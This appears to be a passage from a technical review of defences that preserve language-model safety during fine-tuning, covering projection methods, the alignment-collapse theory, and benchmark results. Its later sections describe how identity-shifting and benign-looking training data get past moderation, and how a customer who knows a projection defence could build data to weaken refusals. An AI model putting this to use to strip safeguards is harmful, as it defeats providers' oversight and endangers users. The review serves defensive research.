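Zhang and colleagues found that GuardSpace's projector prevented most of the harm in their mathematics test with almost no loss of accuracy. This seems to contradict the argument from entanglement, but GuardSpace restricts an adapter's inputs, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues restricted an update's outputs. Their comparison of internal vectors is closer to what GuardSpace does, but it covers only the strongest directions, and an adapter may learn a task from weaker ones. School mathematics may also need little new learning, since the model can already do arithmetic and much of the gain could come from learning the expected answer format. A harder task might need more of the directions that GuardSpace blocks.

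Ponkshe and colleagues projected updates after training, so their experiments may overstate how much accuracy GuardSpace and SafeGrad lose, because those methods let training adapt to the constraint. This ability to adapt also helps harmful training.

The gradient studies are easier to reconcile with shared directions. *Safety at One Shot* and SPF both found that safety gradients occupy a small subspace, but that subspace can lie inside the larger subspace needed for useful learning. SPF also found that safety and task gradients often conflict, which requires some shared directions because gradients in orthogonal subspaces cannot conflict.

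These studies show that a small safety correction can do little harm to a model's usefulness. *Safety at One Shot* reports that moving a damaged model along the 20 strongest directions of a safety gradient restored its original safety. Repairing a model with more than one safe example, however, lowered accuracy noticeably and added little safety. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that increasing the weight ρ on SafeGrad's safety gradient reduced the harmful score from 4.4% to 3.4%. Beyond ρ = 10, safety hardly improved while accuracy kept falling.

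*ASCENT* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. Its method periodically makes a safety correction during fine-tuning. Correcting with the full safety gradient interfered substantially with learning the task, and restricting the correction to a few directions only partly reduced the interference. The complete method, which also removes safety-degrading parts of the task updates, lowered attack success by 24.4 points on average and raised task performance by 0.9 points. Safety and usefulness evidently share some directions, but few enough that a defence does not have to sacrifice one for the other.

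Two other papers report more separation than Ponkshe and colleagues found. Gu, Wang and Mao, in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, describe directions in a model's weights that contribute only to safety. They used these directions to make safety training less damaging to usefulness, which is a different task from preserving safety while a customer trains the model. *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* leaves the weights unchanged and learns edits to the model's internal vectors that are at right angles to directions associated with refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these edits kept task accuracy competitive and lowered attack success on three sets of harmful prompts, compared with standard fine-tuning. This is a counterexample to the idea that shared activation directions rule out a practical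 defence, but it doesn't show that the refusal directions affect only safety.

### Whether different prompts identify the same region

Even a subspace that separates safety from usefulness would protect little if it changed with the prompts used to find it. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence on prompts in methods that select individual weights, neurons or layers instead of directions. They applied each method to ten sets of harmful prompts and measured the overlap by dividing the number of components selected for all ten sets by the number selected for at least one.

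They could not reproduce the layer method's results. For the other three methods, the shared fraction was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, but 0.01 in one case. Excluding components that also mattered for ordinary instructions lowered the shared fraction sharply, for example from 0.62 to 0.16 for neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Li and colleagues conclude that these methods don't find a stable safety region, but the selections overlap more than they would by chance. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing. When one method selected 1% of Llama-2's weights, the shared fraction was 0.29, or 0.18 after excluding weights important for ordinary instructions. There seems to be a common core, along with many weights that matter only for particular prompts.

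The shared fraction depended on the source of the prompts. Among neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that were not important for ordinary instructions, adding a tenth prompt set from the same source as most of the others reduced the shared fraction by 3.3%. Adding one from a different source reduced it by 23.7%. A provider who tests a safety region only on prompts from the collection used to find it could therefore overestimate how much of the model's safety the region covers.

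## Does an update that starts out harmless stay harmless?

An update can be at right angles to every safety direction when training starts and still turn towards one later. Springer and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give conditions under which this happens and conclude that projecting updates away from safety directions gives only temporary protection. They cite GuardSpace as an example. Their mathematics explains how training without a projector can drift into harm, but it doesn't describe training with one. A fixed projector has a different weakness, because the directions it needs to block may change as the weights move.

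### Measuring sensitivity with the Fisher matrix

Some weight changes alter a model's safe answers much more than others, and the Fisher information matrix measures how much. For each safe answer, let v be the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives it. The Fisher matrix F is the average of vvᵀ over many answers. A small weight change Δ then raises the KL divergence from the original model's answers by about

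½ΔᵀFΔ.

Springer and colleagues use this divergence as their safety loss. The eigenvectors of F with large eigenvalues are the sensitive directions. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, and F has eigenvalue 0 along x and 8 along y. The safety loss is then 4y². Increasing y to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.04, while changing x doesn't affect it.

The formula has no term proportional to Δ because Springer and colleagues assume the aligned model already behaves ideally on the safety prompts, so no change can improve it. In an appendix, they replace this with a weaker assumption about how fast safety falls near the starting point.

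Benign fine-tuning often weakens safety far more than a random step of the same length would, so its path can't be random. A random step rarely does much damage because, in a space of n weights, a step of length η raises the safety loss on average by only η²/(2n) times the sum of F's eigenvalues. With a million weights and a single sensitive direction of eigenvalue 8, that is 0.000004η².

To check that only a few directions are sensitive, Springer and colleagues took gradients from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails and compressed each to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix fell steeply, but partly because 100 gradients can't produce a matrix of rank above 100. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test by comparing 100 safety examples with 100 science questions. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the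 sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for safety and 27% for science, so safety seems more concentrated.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights, H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and P the projector onto the sensitive subspace. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: a few eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
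- Initial orthogonality: the starting gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: ‖√F·PHg‖ ≥ γ, where γ is greater than zero and √F is the matrix whose square is F.

Training moves the weights along −g. Because g changes as the weights move, they also accelerate along the product Hg, which bends their path. Curvature coupling means that part of this acceleration points into the sensitive subspace.

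Suppose the fine-tuning loss in the two-weight model is x + xy. Its gradient is (1 + y, x), which equals (1, 0) at the start. The first step therefore lowers x and leaves y unchanged, so a provider who checked only that step would see no threat to safety. Once x is negative, the second component of the gradient is negative too, so training starts to raise y. Here Hg = (0, 1), which points straight along the sensitive direction, and γ can be as large as √8.

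### From quadratic drift to the fourth power

Springer and colleagues study gradient flow, the limit of training with infinitely small steps. Time t corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Early in training,

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + (t²/2)Hg,

where θ(t) stands for the weights at time t. In the example this gives x ≈ −t and y ≈ t²/2. The safety loss is then 4(t²/2)² = t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

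The general argument has the same two steps. The first theorem shows that the drift into the sensitive subspace, weighted by √F, is at least γt²/2 minus smaller corrections. The second shows that the safety loss is at least half the square of that weighted drift, again with a correction. Together they suggest a loss of at least γ²t⁴/8, which is t⁴ when γ = √8.

The safety loss grows as the fourth power of t only while t is small. The exact solution for the example is y = cosh t − 1, which gives a loss of 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.0016 at t = 0.2. Between t = 1 and t = 2 the loss rises from 1.2 to 30.5, a factor of about 26, whereas fourth-power growth would give a factor of 16. Initial orthogonality does keep the early loss small. If the starting gradient had a component of length 1 along y, the loss would be about 4t², or 0.04 at t = 0.1, which is 400 times as large. A short trial run can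 therefore look safe even when a longer run would cause a large safety loss.

### Adding a projector

Springer and colleagues argue that curvature inevitably bends the path back into sensitive regions unless the defender keeps updating the projection. But their theorem describes weights that follow −g without any constraint. A projector applied at every step changes the motion to

dθ/dt = −(I − P)g.

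Multiplying both sides by P gives zero, because P(I − P) = 0. So the weights never move within the subspace that P blocks, however curved the fine-tuning loss is. In the example, y and the safety loss stay at zero, while x still falls to −t. The projector only slightly reduces the customer's benefit from fine-tuning. At t = 0.5, the fine-tuning loss is −0.50 with the projector and −0.59 without it.

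The theorem counts against a defence that inspects only the starting gradient, such as a filter that accepts any dataset whose first update looks harmless. Guo and colleagues ranked examples from Alpaca, the set of general instructions used in the SaLoRA tests, by how closely their gradients matched the gradient from openly harmful data. They then trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 examples that matched least, which took 25 steps at the stated batch size. The attack success rate still rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. The experiment shows that a harmless-looking first gradient is poor protection, but it doesn't isolate curvature, because a weak match with one harmful gradient doesn't guarantee orthogonality to every safety direction.

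SafeGrad already avoids the problem in the two-weight example because it recomputes the safety gradient as training proceeds. With step size η, that gradient is zero for the first two steps, and y rises to η². From the third step on, the conflict rule removes the upward movement in y, so the safety loss stays at 4η⁴ instead of growing with t.

### When the sensitive directions turn

A fixed projector can fail when the safe region curves. Suppose the safety loss is 4(y − x²/2)², so that the safest weights lie along the curve y = x²/2 instead of the line y = 0. F is the same as before at the starting point, but as x moves away from zero, the sensitive direction turns from (0, 1) towards (−x, 1). A projector that holds y at zero lets the weights move only along a straight line, and the safe curve rises away from them.

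An updated projector blocks the sensitive direction at the current weights. The table gives the safety loss when x reaches −1. Every row uses the same fine-tuning loss. In the last row, the defender computes the projector at the start and again after each tenth of the distance.

| Training | Straight safe region: 4y² | Curved safe region: 4(y − x²/2)² |
|---|---|---|
| No projector | 0.69 | 0.03 |
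| Fixed projector | 0 | 1.00 |
| Projector computed ten times | 0 | 0.01 |

In the curved case, the fixed projector does much worse than no projector, because the path of unprotected training happens to curve the same way as the safe region. A different fine-tuning loss could make the path curve the other way, so this result isn't a reason to abandon projection. But it shows that a direction that is harmless at the start can become harmful later, even when the projector works as designed.

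The same example shows a gap in the proof of the fourth-power law. The correction in the second theorem can be as large as a multiple of the cube of the distance moved. Distance grows in proportion to t, so the correction can be of order t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small. In the curved case, all three parts of the Alignment Instability Condition hold with the same λ and γ, and unprotected training still drifts to y ≈ t²/2, but the safety loss is only about t⁸/16. The condition therefore doesn't guarantee fourth-power damage without a further limit on how the sensitive directions turn.

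### What the appendix proves

An appendix to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* does consider turning directions. It assumes that F changes by at most L times the distance moved. A standard result in matrix theory, the Davis–Kahan theorem, then limits how far the sensitive subspace can turn. After the weights have moved a distance D, the old and new projectors differ by at most

2LD/Λ,

where Λ is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue inside the sensitive subspace and the largest one outside it. Springer and colleagues subtract the effect of this turning, which they write as ρt², from the drift of γt²/2. They conclude that the fourth-power law survives if γ is greater than ρ, although their own inequality needs γ to be greater than 2ρ. The curved example fails either test, since ρ is at least as large as γ there.

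This result still concerns unprotected training. It puts an upper bound on how fast the sensitive directions can turn, but doesn't show that they turn at all, so it doesn't prove that a fixed projector fails or that an updated one succeeds.

The same limit is still useful for judging a fixed projector. If the weights have moved a distance D at right angles to the original sensitive subspace, the part of that movement inside the new subspace is at most 2LD²/Λ. The safety loss depends on the square of this part, so it can grow as the fourth power of distance, as in the curved example. With a fixed projector, this growth depends on how fast the sensitive directions turn, and without one it also depends on how the fine-tuning loss curves. A provider could have a serious problem with one of these factors and none with the other.

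Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), including Springer, later restated the framework in an abstract that they seem to have posted under the wrong title, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. They still hold that the three properties guarantee degradation, but they now claim only that the results give conditions "under which static first-order protection can fail". That wording fits the mathematics better than a claim that all such protection must fail.

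GuardSpace avoids this problem on its reference prompts. Exact projectors in every trained layer keep the responses to those prompts unchanged, so their sensitivity to the adapter is zero throughout training and there is no sensitive direction that could rotate.

The same isn't true of Peng and colleagues' method, which projects only one matrix in each block. Suppose a harmful prompt originally gives that matrix the input (1, 0), so the projector allows changes to the weights on the second coordinate. If training elsewhere in the model shifts the input to (1, 0.2), lowering one of those weights by 10 lowers the output by 2.

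### Seven datasets and an overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested their account on two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned each on seven datasets, once with LoRA and once by training all the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 AdvBench prompts for harm on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average grades, with the datasets grouped as in the paper.

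| Fine-tuning data | Group | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | Benign | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | Benign | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | Benign | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 selected Alpaca instructions | Seemingly benign | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
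| 100 examples of risky financial advice | Seemingly benign | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | Seemingly benign | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | Harmful | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The selected Alpaca instructions came from an earlier study, which used gradients to find ordinary examples that would weaken Llama-2's safety. Springer and colleagues found that when they trained all the weights, the seemingly benign sets did nearly as much damage to Qwen as the openly harmful set, and much more damage to Llama than the benign sets. The differences between these groups were less clear with LoRA. Training on mathematics harmed Qwen more than training on the selected Alpaca instructions, which barely affected Llama.

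Springer and colleagues write that every fine-tuning run raised harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness grade fell from 1.11 to 1.10 after both LoRA training on summaries and LoRA training on mathematics. The difference is negligible, so these two runs appear to have done no measurable damage, which counts against a claim that alignment loss is unavoidable.

To connect the damage to geometry, they computed an overlap score for each weight matrix:

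ΔᵀFΔ,

where Δ is the finished weight change after the same random compression as the gradients. A high score means that fine-tuning moved the weights a long way along directions that were sensitive at the start. When they trained all the weights, the score was higher for the financial and medical advice than for the benign data, and close to the score for openly harmful data. It didn't clearly separate the selected Alpaca instructions from the benign sets, even though those instructions raised both models' harm grades to about 3.7.

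The score had no clear relation to harm under LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA either adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or strengthens the curvature coupling. This is a practical problem either way, because most projection defences work on LoRA adapters. A provider couldn't rely on this score to decide whether a customer's adapter is safe.

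Even where the score works, it tests only part of the theory. The score is twice the quadratic estimate of the safety loss, so its success supports the idea that movement in sensitive directions causes harm. It doesn't show that curvature caused the movement, because a small starting component along those directions would also produce a high score. The experiments also didn't measure harm at successive times to check for fourth-power growth. Computing the score requires the finished weight change, so a provider can do it only after training, though before testing the model on harmful prompts.

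Springer and colleagues left a direct measurement of curvature to future work because of the computation it requires. The matrix H is far too large to store for a language model, but their theorem requires only the product Hg. A researcher can approximate Hg by computing the gradient at the starting weights and again a short distance along g, then dividing the difference by that distance. Comparing Hg for benign and harmful datasets would test the proposed mechanism much more directly than the overlap score does.

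### Evidence that sensitivity changes during training

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 benign examples from Dolly, another set of general instructions, and measured the total weight change along a safety direction and a danger direction at every step. The weights drifted cumulatively towards danger as safety fell. This is consistent with a training path that gradually turns harmful, but it doesn't identify the cause. A small, constant component in the danger direction would make the drift grow linearly with time, while curvature alone would make it grow quadratically at first.

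Guo and colleagues measured the Fisher matrix at different stages. Extra safety training lowered its largest eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Training on 100 benign examples then raised the largest eigenvalue by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the final layer, while those in the middle layers kept falling. For the science questions, the corresponding factor was only 1.2. A defence that uses each layer's sensitivity before fine-tuning to choose which layers to protect could therefore underestimate the final layer's sensitivity.

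Part of this rise may be a result of lost safety rather than its cause. Guo and colleagues computed their safety gradients on fixed refusal answers. If a model refuses with probability p, and one weight sets the log-odds of refusing, the squared gradient for that weight is (1 − p)². This is 0.0001 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. A model that becomes less likely to refuse will therefore show a larger value even if the sensitive direction stays the same.

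They also copied internal vectors from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, and found that copying the final layer's vector restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing words over complying ones. They take this as evidence that the final layer causes the change. But the model computes its next word directly from that vector, so replacing it would restore most of the original preference even if the damage began in an earlier layer.

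Changes in eigenvalues also don't show whether a fixed projector fails. A projector that blocks a sensitive direction still works if that direction becomes ten times as sensitive but doesn't turn. The missing measurement is the angle between the sensitive subspaces before and after training, preferably for a model trained with a projector.

The evidence on whether the geometry survives fine-tuning is mixed. Three classifiers that screen prompts and answers for harm lost part of their safety structure after training on benign data, and one of them, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful inputs to refusing none. However, researchers who repair fine-tuned chat models have found that the loss on harmful content keeps much of its geometric structure across fine-tuning methods, and they use that structure, with second-order optimisation, to restore refusals. Both findings could be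 right, because the classifiers do a different job from chat models.

### Fixed and updated projectors in practice

The most relevant test of a fixed projector comes from GuardSpace. Zhang and colleagues trained adapters with and without the projector and measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI after each epoch. The rate stayed near its minimum from the first epoch to the eighth with the projector, but passed 20% after six or seven epochs without it.

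If safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time, eight times as much training would multiply it by 4,096, so a projector that gave only brief protection should have shown some sign of failure. The test isn't conclusive, because safety loss can grow before refusals turn into compliance, and eight epochs on a small dataset may not move the weights far enough. Still, it is better evidence about GuardSpace than a theorem about training without a projector. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the null space of the harmful prompts changed.

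*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) also uses a fixed subspace, for the screening classifiers. It finds the directions that best separate the internal vectors of harmful and benign examples in the original model, and keeps those directions fixed throughout fine-tuning. A fixed reference can be sensible even when unprotected training destroys the geometry, as long as the defence prevents that change rather than assuming it won't happen.

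*SafeAnchor* (2026), a method for models that learn several subject areas in turn, updates its subspace instead. After each subject, it recomputes the Fisher matrix on safety data and keeps enough eigenvectors to account for 90% of the total. It then merges the new directions with the old ones and drops the weakest. This tracks changes between subjects but not within one long training run.

Merging old and new directions can leave too little room for learning. In the two-weight example, once x has moved, the old direction (0, 1) and the new direction (−x, 1) span the whole plane, so a projector that blocked both would stop all learning. A large model has far more room, but the protected subspace would still grow with every update unless old directions were removed. Removing them leaves room for the customer's task but risks discarding one that still matters. Recomputing F also doesn't make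 up for a narrow reference set.

Guo and colleagues tested a different way to handle curvature, adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). At each step, ASAM searches for a nearby point where the fine-tuning loss is higher and uses the gradient there, which steers training towards flatter regions. This should reduce the drift if curvature in the fine-tuning loss causes it. The table gives attack success rates after training on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. "Extra safety" marks models first trained on about 10,000 refusals, which brought their attack success rate to zero.

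| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B: 100 | 5,000 | Llama, extra safety: 100 | 5,000 | Qwen2.5-7B, extra safety: 100 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 75.4% | 71.2% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| All weights, ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 42.1% | 49.4% | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 11.0% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

ASAM helped in every column, but far from enough to keep the models safe. The comparison puts it at a slight disadvantage, because its smaller batch size gave it twice as many steps. LoRA did much better at 100 examples, probably because it changed the models less, but lost part of its advantage at 5,000.

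Training all weights on 5,000 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it damaged much more than the model's safety. With LoRA, the score was still 65.3% after training, so the rise in attack success from 2.4% to 44.8% is a clearer sign of gradual safety loss. Neither LoRA nor ASAM singles out safety-sensitive directions, so these results don't show how a projector that followed those directions would perform over the same 5,000 examples.

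## Identity shifting, benign-looking data and attackers who know the defence

The Alpaca examples that damaged Llama contain no harmful answers, so a provider screening the training data for harmful text would have little reason to reject them. Projection should have an advantage over screening here because it acts on the weight update, regardless of the content of the training text. The published scores only partly support this. Customers who also know how the defence works are harder to defend against, and researchers have barely begun to test defences against them.

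### Early evidence

In 2023, Qi and colleagues designed identity shifting to get past moderation of training data. The examples restate the model's new identity or have it carry out harmless requests in that role. Fine-tuning on ten of them raised the harmfulness rate by up to 87.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 points for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Ten openly harmful examples raised it by 87.0 and 49.7 points, so the examples without harmful answers were at least as damaging. The comparison slightly favours identity shifting, because its figures are the highest of several runs.

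*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the share of harmful prompts the model answered rose from 0% to 99.8%. Brief training on ten harmful prompts, paired with refusals from the original model, lowered it to 0.77%. The harmful test prompts addressed the model by its new identity, so 99.8% is the rate an attacker could get, and the rate for harmful prompts that didn't use that identity might be lower.

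Qi and colleagues also found that ordinary benign datasets weaken safety. He, Xia and Henderson then found, in *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), that some benign examples do far more damage than others. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the damaging ones as close to known harmful examples. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists three other explanations that researchers have proposed: the damage comes from statistical outliers, it comes from data similar to the model's alignment data, or general instructions do more damage than narrow tasks. These could all be partly right. Springer and colleagues found that selected instructions did much more harm than random ones only in some settings, which suggests that no single explanation works for every model and training method.

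### Models that recognise harm but comply anyway

Benign fine-tuning seems to leave a model able to recognise harmful requests. The same 2026 study examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. A linear classifier could still detect harmfulness from the models' internal vectors even as their refusals degraded. *DataShield* (2026) found much the same in Llama-3-8B, where harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate after benign fine-tuning. The model's measured perception of how harmful a prompt was barely changed, while its measured tendency to comply rose considerably more.

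This seems to conflict with the SaLoRA study, where classifiers lost more than 10% accuracy after fine-tuning. But those classifiers were trained on the original model and tested on the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning rotates the direction that represents harmfulness, an old classifier will do worse even though a new one could still detect harmfulness.

A provider therefore can't confirm that a model is safe by checking that it still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. A defence needs to protect the connection between recognising harm and refusing. GuardSpace does this directly for prompts like those in its reference set by freezing the layers' whole response to them. SafeGrad and SPF also cover the connection, because they measure how training affects safe answers. Safe LoRA measures neither recognition nor refusal, and relies on the alignment difference containing the connection.

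### When filters and projectors act

Hu and colleagues compared the scores that OpenAI's moderation tool gave to several datasets and found that the tool couldn't distinguish identity-shifting data from ordinary instructions or dialogue summaries. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* likewise says that toxicity detectors can remove openly harmful text but miss benign examples that weaken safety.

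Safe LoRA acts on a layer only when its similarity score is below the threshold, and SafeGrad and SPF act only when the customer's gradient conflicts with safety. Like other projection defences, they don't use the text of the training data, and they can help against identity shifting only if such data meets these conditions.

GradShield provides some evidence on this. It is a filter, but it judges each training example x by its gradient instead of its text:

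F(x) = u(x)·∇S.

Here u(x) is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss on that example, after any rescaling by the optimiser. S measures how strongly the model prefers to start its answer to a harmful prompt with a refusing word rather than a complying one, and ∇S is the gradient of S. Training moves the weights along −u(x), so a positive F(x) means a step on this example would weaken the refusal. This is essentially SafeGrad's test for conflict, with the sign reversed because S rises as the model gets safer. GradShield discards the examples with the highest scores, whereas SafeGrad keeps all the data and removes part of the gradient.

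Identity-shifting examples generally scored higher than benign ones, so their gradients conflict with safety and should trigger SafeGrad's rule. But S depends only on how an answer begins, and identity shifting trains the model to begin by agreeing, so data that weakened refusals in some other way might score lower.

Ordinary benign data is harder for these methods to handle because it produced almost no conflict on average in Yi and colleagues' tests. When Guo and colleagues trained on the benign examples with the least conflict, attack success exceeded 52% for every version of the aligned model, so damage doesn't require conflict. SafeGrad's added safety gradient could still help because it acts at every step.

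### Scores on identity shifting

The papers that introduced Safe LoRA, AsFT, SaLoRA, GuardSpace, SafeGrad and SPARD did not test identity shifting. The omission is partly due to researchers' habits. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing fine-tuning defences, criticises earlier toolkits for covering too narrow a range of datasets and scenarios.

Hu and colleagues did test Safe LoRA on identity-shifting data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogues to summarise and 100 identity-shifting examples, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The table gives each average ± its standard deviation.

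| Defence | Attack success rate | Average harm grade (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 1.00 |
| None | 75% ± 12 | 3.75 |
| Safe LoRA | 62% ± 29 | 3.27 |
| Llama Guard filter | 53% ± 25 | 2.98 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 29% ± 14 | 1.92 |
| BEA | 11% ± 17 | 1.37 |
| SafeInstr | 8% ± 4 | 1.24 |
| GradShield | 1% ± 1 | 1.01 |

All the fine-tuned models summarised about equally well. With five runs and this much variation, Safe LoRA's 13-point improvement could easily be chance. The moderation filter did better than expected from its scores, presumably because it removed some of the identity-shifting examples, but the attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of prompts.

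Safe LoRA also failed in the same study when the harmful examples were explicit. The attack success rate was 99% with Safe LoRA and 98% with no defence, so I would not conclude that Safe LoRA is particularly weak against identity shifting.

Hsu and colleagues' results were much better, and the choice of threshold may explain part of the gap. In an early version of their paper, they report that Llama-2-7B-Chat needed edits to about 11% of its adapted layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 35%, so a threshold that suits one model could leave another almost unprotected.

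SafeInstr, which only adds safe examples to the training data, did well on identity shifting, but 93% of attacks succeeded when the data was openly harmful. It also did well on identity shifting in *LoX*, which strengthens the safety subspace before fine-tuning instead of projecting the update afterwards. The attack succeeded on 84% of prompts with no defence, 42% with *LoX* and 14% with SafeInstr. A projection defence that beats ordinary fine-tuning on identity shifting may therefore still be worse than adding a few safe examples.

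The runs behind the *LoX* average vary widely. Three runs of the same experiment gave 12%, 38% and 77%. On Mistral, three runs with no defence gave 68%, 0% and 42%. A single run of identity shifting is therefore very weak evidence about a defence, and even an average of three is a rough estimate.

### Repair with a single refusal

*Safety at One Shot* reports the most detailed scores for data without harmful answers. Its one-refusal repair relies on the same idea as SPF, although it is not a projection. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning, then after the repair.

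| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| Identity shifting | 84.5%, 0.0% | 81.8%, 15.5% | 90.3%, 9.7% |
| Database queries | 18.5%, 0.0% | 34.5%, 17.0% | 27.0%, 9.7% |
| Mathematics | 7.6%, 0.0% | 29.4%, 16.4% | 14.5%, 9.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9%, 0.0% | 45.2%, 18.5% | 33.9%, 10.3% |

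The repair left every model safer than the original, and scores on the three benign tasks fell by at most 0.3 points. The identity-shifting tests had no accompanying task, so we can't tell from them whether those repaired models had started to refuse too much. This is a real possibility, because the models began to reject harmless questions when the researchers applied the correction directly along the main safety directions at more than 1.2 times its standard size.

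Zhang, Hu and colleagues report near-complete recovery for SPF. This agrees with the repair results, as expected, since the two methods use nearly the same safety direction. Replication by a separate team would make the finding more convincing, given how differently Safe LoRA performed when other teams tested it.

The projection defences have a better record on ordinary benign tasks, as in the tests of GuardSpace and AsFT on clean mathematics data. For Llama-2 trained on Alpaca, the early version of the Safe LoRA paper reports harm grades of 1.05 with the fast substitute for the projector and 1.06 with the exact formula. The one-refusal repair cut the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained to write database queries from 15.4% to zero in about a minute of computing time. Lisa reduced the rate to 12.0% and BEA to 6.9%. STAR-DSS, which adjusts the training signal word by word, also reached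 zero but took nearly two and a half hours.

### When data can do harm despite a projection

An informed customer wants the model to answer certain harmful prompts, which may differ from those in the provider's reference set. Let s be the gradient of the provider's safety loss, and h the gradient of a safety loss on the customer's chosen prompts. Suppose both have length 1 and the cosine between them is c. Then

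h = cs + √(1 − c²) n,

where n is a direction of length 1 at right angles to s. It represents the part of the customer's target that the reference set misses.

When the customer's gradient u conflicts with s, SafeGrad's rule removes its component along s. To first order, a step of size η then raises the safety loss on the customer's prompts by

−η√(1 − c²)(u·n).

The data can therefore do harm only if u·n is negative, meaning that training pushes against the part of h that s misses. If c is 0.9, the square root is 0.44, so the most harm a gradient of given length can do in one step falls by 56%. If c is 0.99, it falls by 86%. Even a reference set that closely resembles the customer's target can leave enough room for harm to be useful to an attacker.

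SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient to every step, which lowers the loss on the customer's prompts by ηc when ρ is 1. With c at 0.9, the customer's gradient would have to be more than twice as long as the safety gradient to do any net harm. But the length of the safety gradient isn't fixed. SafeGrad's KL loss has almost no gradient while the model's answers to the reference prompts stay the same, so it would do very little to oppose an update that changed only the answers to other prompts.

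The overlap figures in *Safety at One Shot* give a rough idea of how much room there might be. With an overlap between 0.75 and 0.94, a typical direction in the smaller subspace has between a half and a quarter of its length outside the larger one. These figures come from comparing refusals with refusals and cover only output directions, so the room could be larger for harms that the reference set doesn't represent.

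The same reasoning applies to the other defences. Safe LoRA leaves a gap in the alignment subspace and in the layers above the threshold, and GuardSpace leaves one in the null space.

*Safety Anchor* argues that redundancy leaves such routes open, but the argument is stronger for someone who controls training than for a customer who supplies text. The customer can't choose u freely and has to find acceptable-looking examples whose gradients point in the required direction. The effect also has to survive many training steps and carry over to the prompts the customer cares about. Nobody has shown how often such data exists.

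### What the customer would need to know

A customer needs the model's weights to calculate s, h or a null space. If the provider fine-tunes a public model, the customer already has them. If the weights are private, the customer would have to work with a similar public model and hope the results transfer.

The customer would also want the reference set, but keeping it secret may not help gradient methods much. *Safety at One Shot* repaired harmfully fine-tuned models with seven different refusals, three from public datasets and four written by different language models. The final attack success rate ranged from 0% to 0.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 9.8% to 11.7% for Qwen. If almost any refusal identifies the main safety direction, a customer can estimate that direction without seeing the provider's examples.

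For the same reason, replacing one refusal example with a similar one would hardly change what the provider protects. New examples help if they cover behaviour that the old ones missed.

Secrecy could matter more for GuardSpace, because its unprotected directions depend on the exact prompts used to build its projector. A provider could keep a large private pool of prompts and draw a different sample for each customer. An attacker would then need data that works against most of the possible projectors. The provider should also test the finished model on a separate private set of prompts, because a test that reused the projector's prompts would miss the same harms the projector missed.

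### Tests with adaptive attackers

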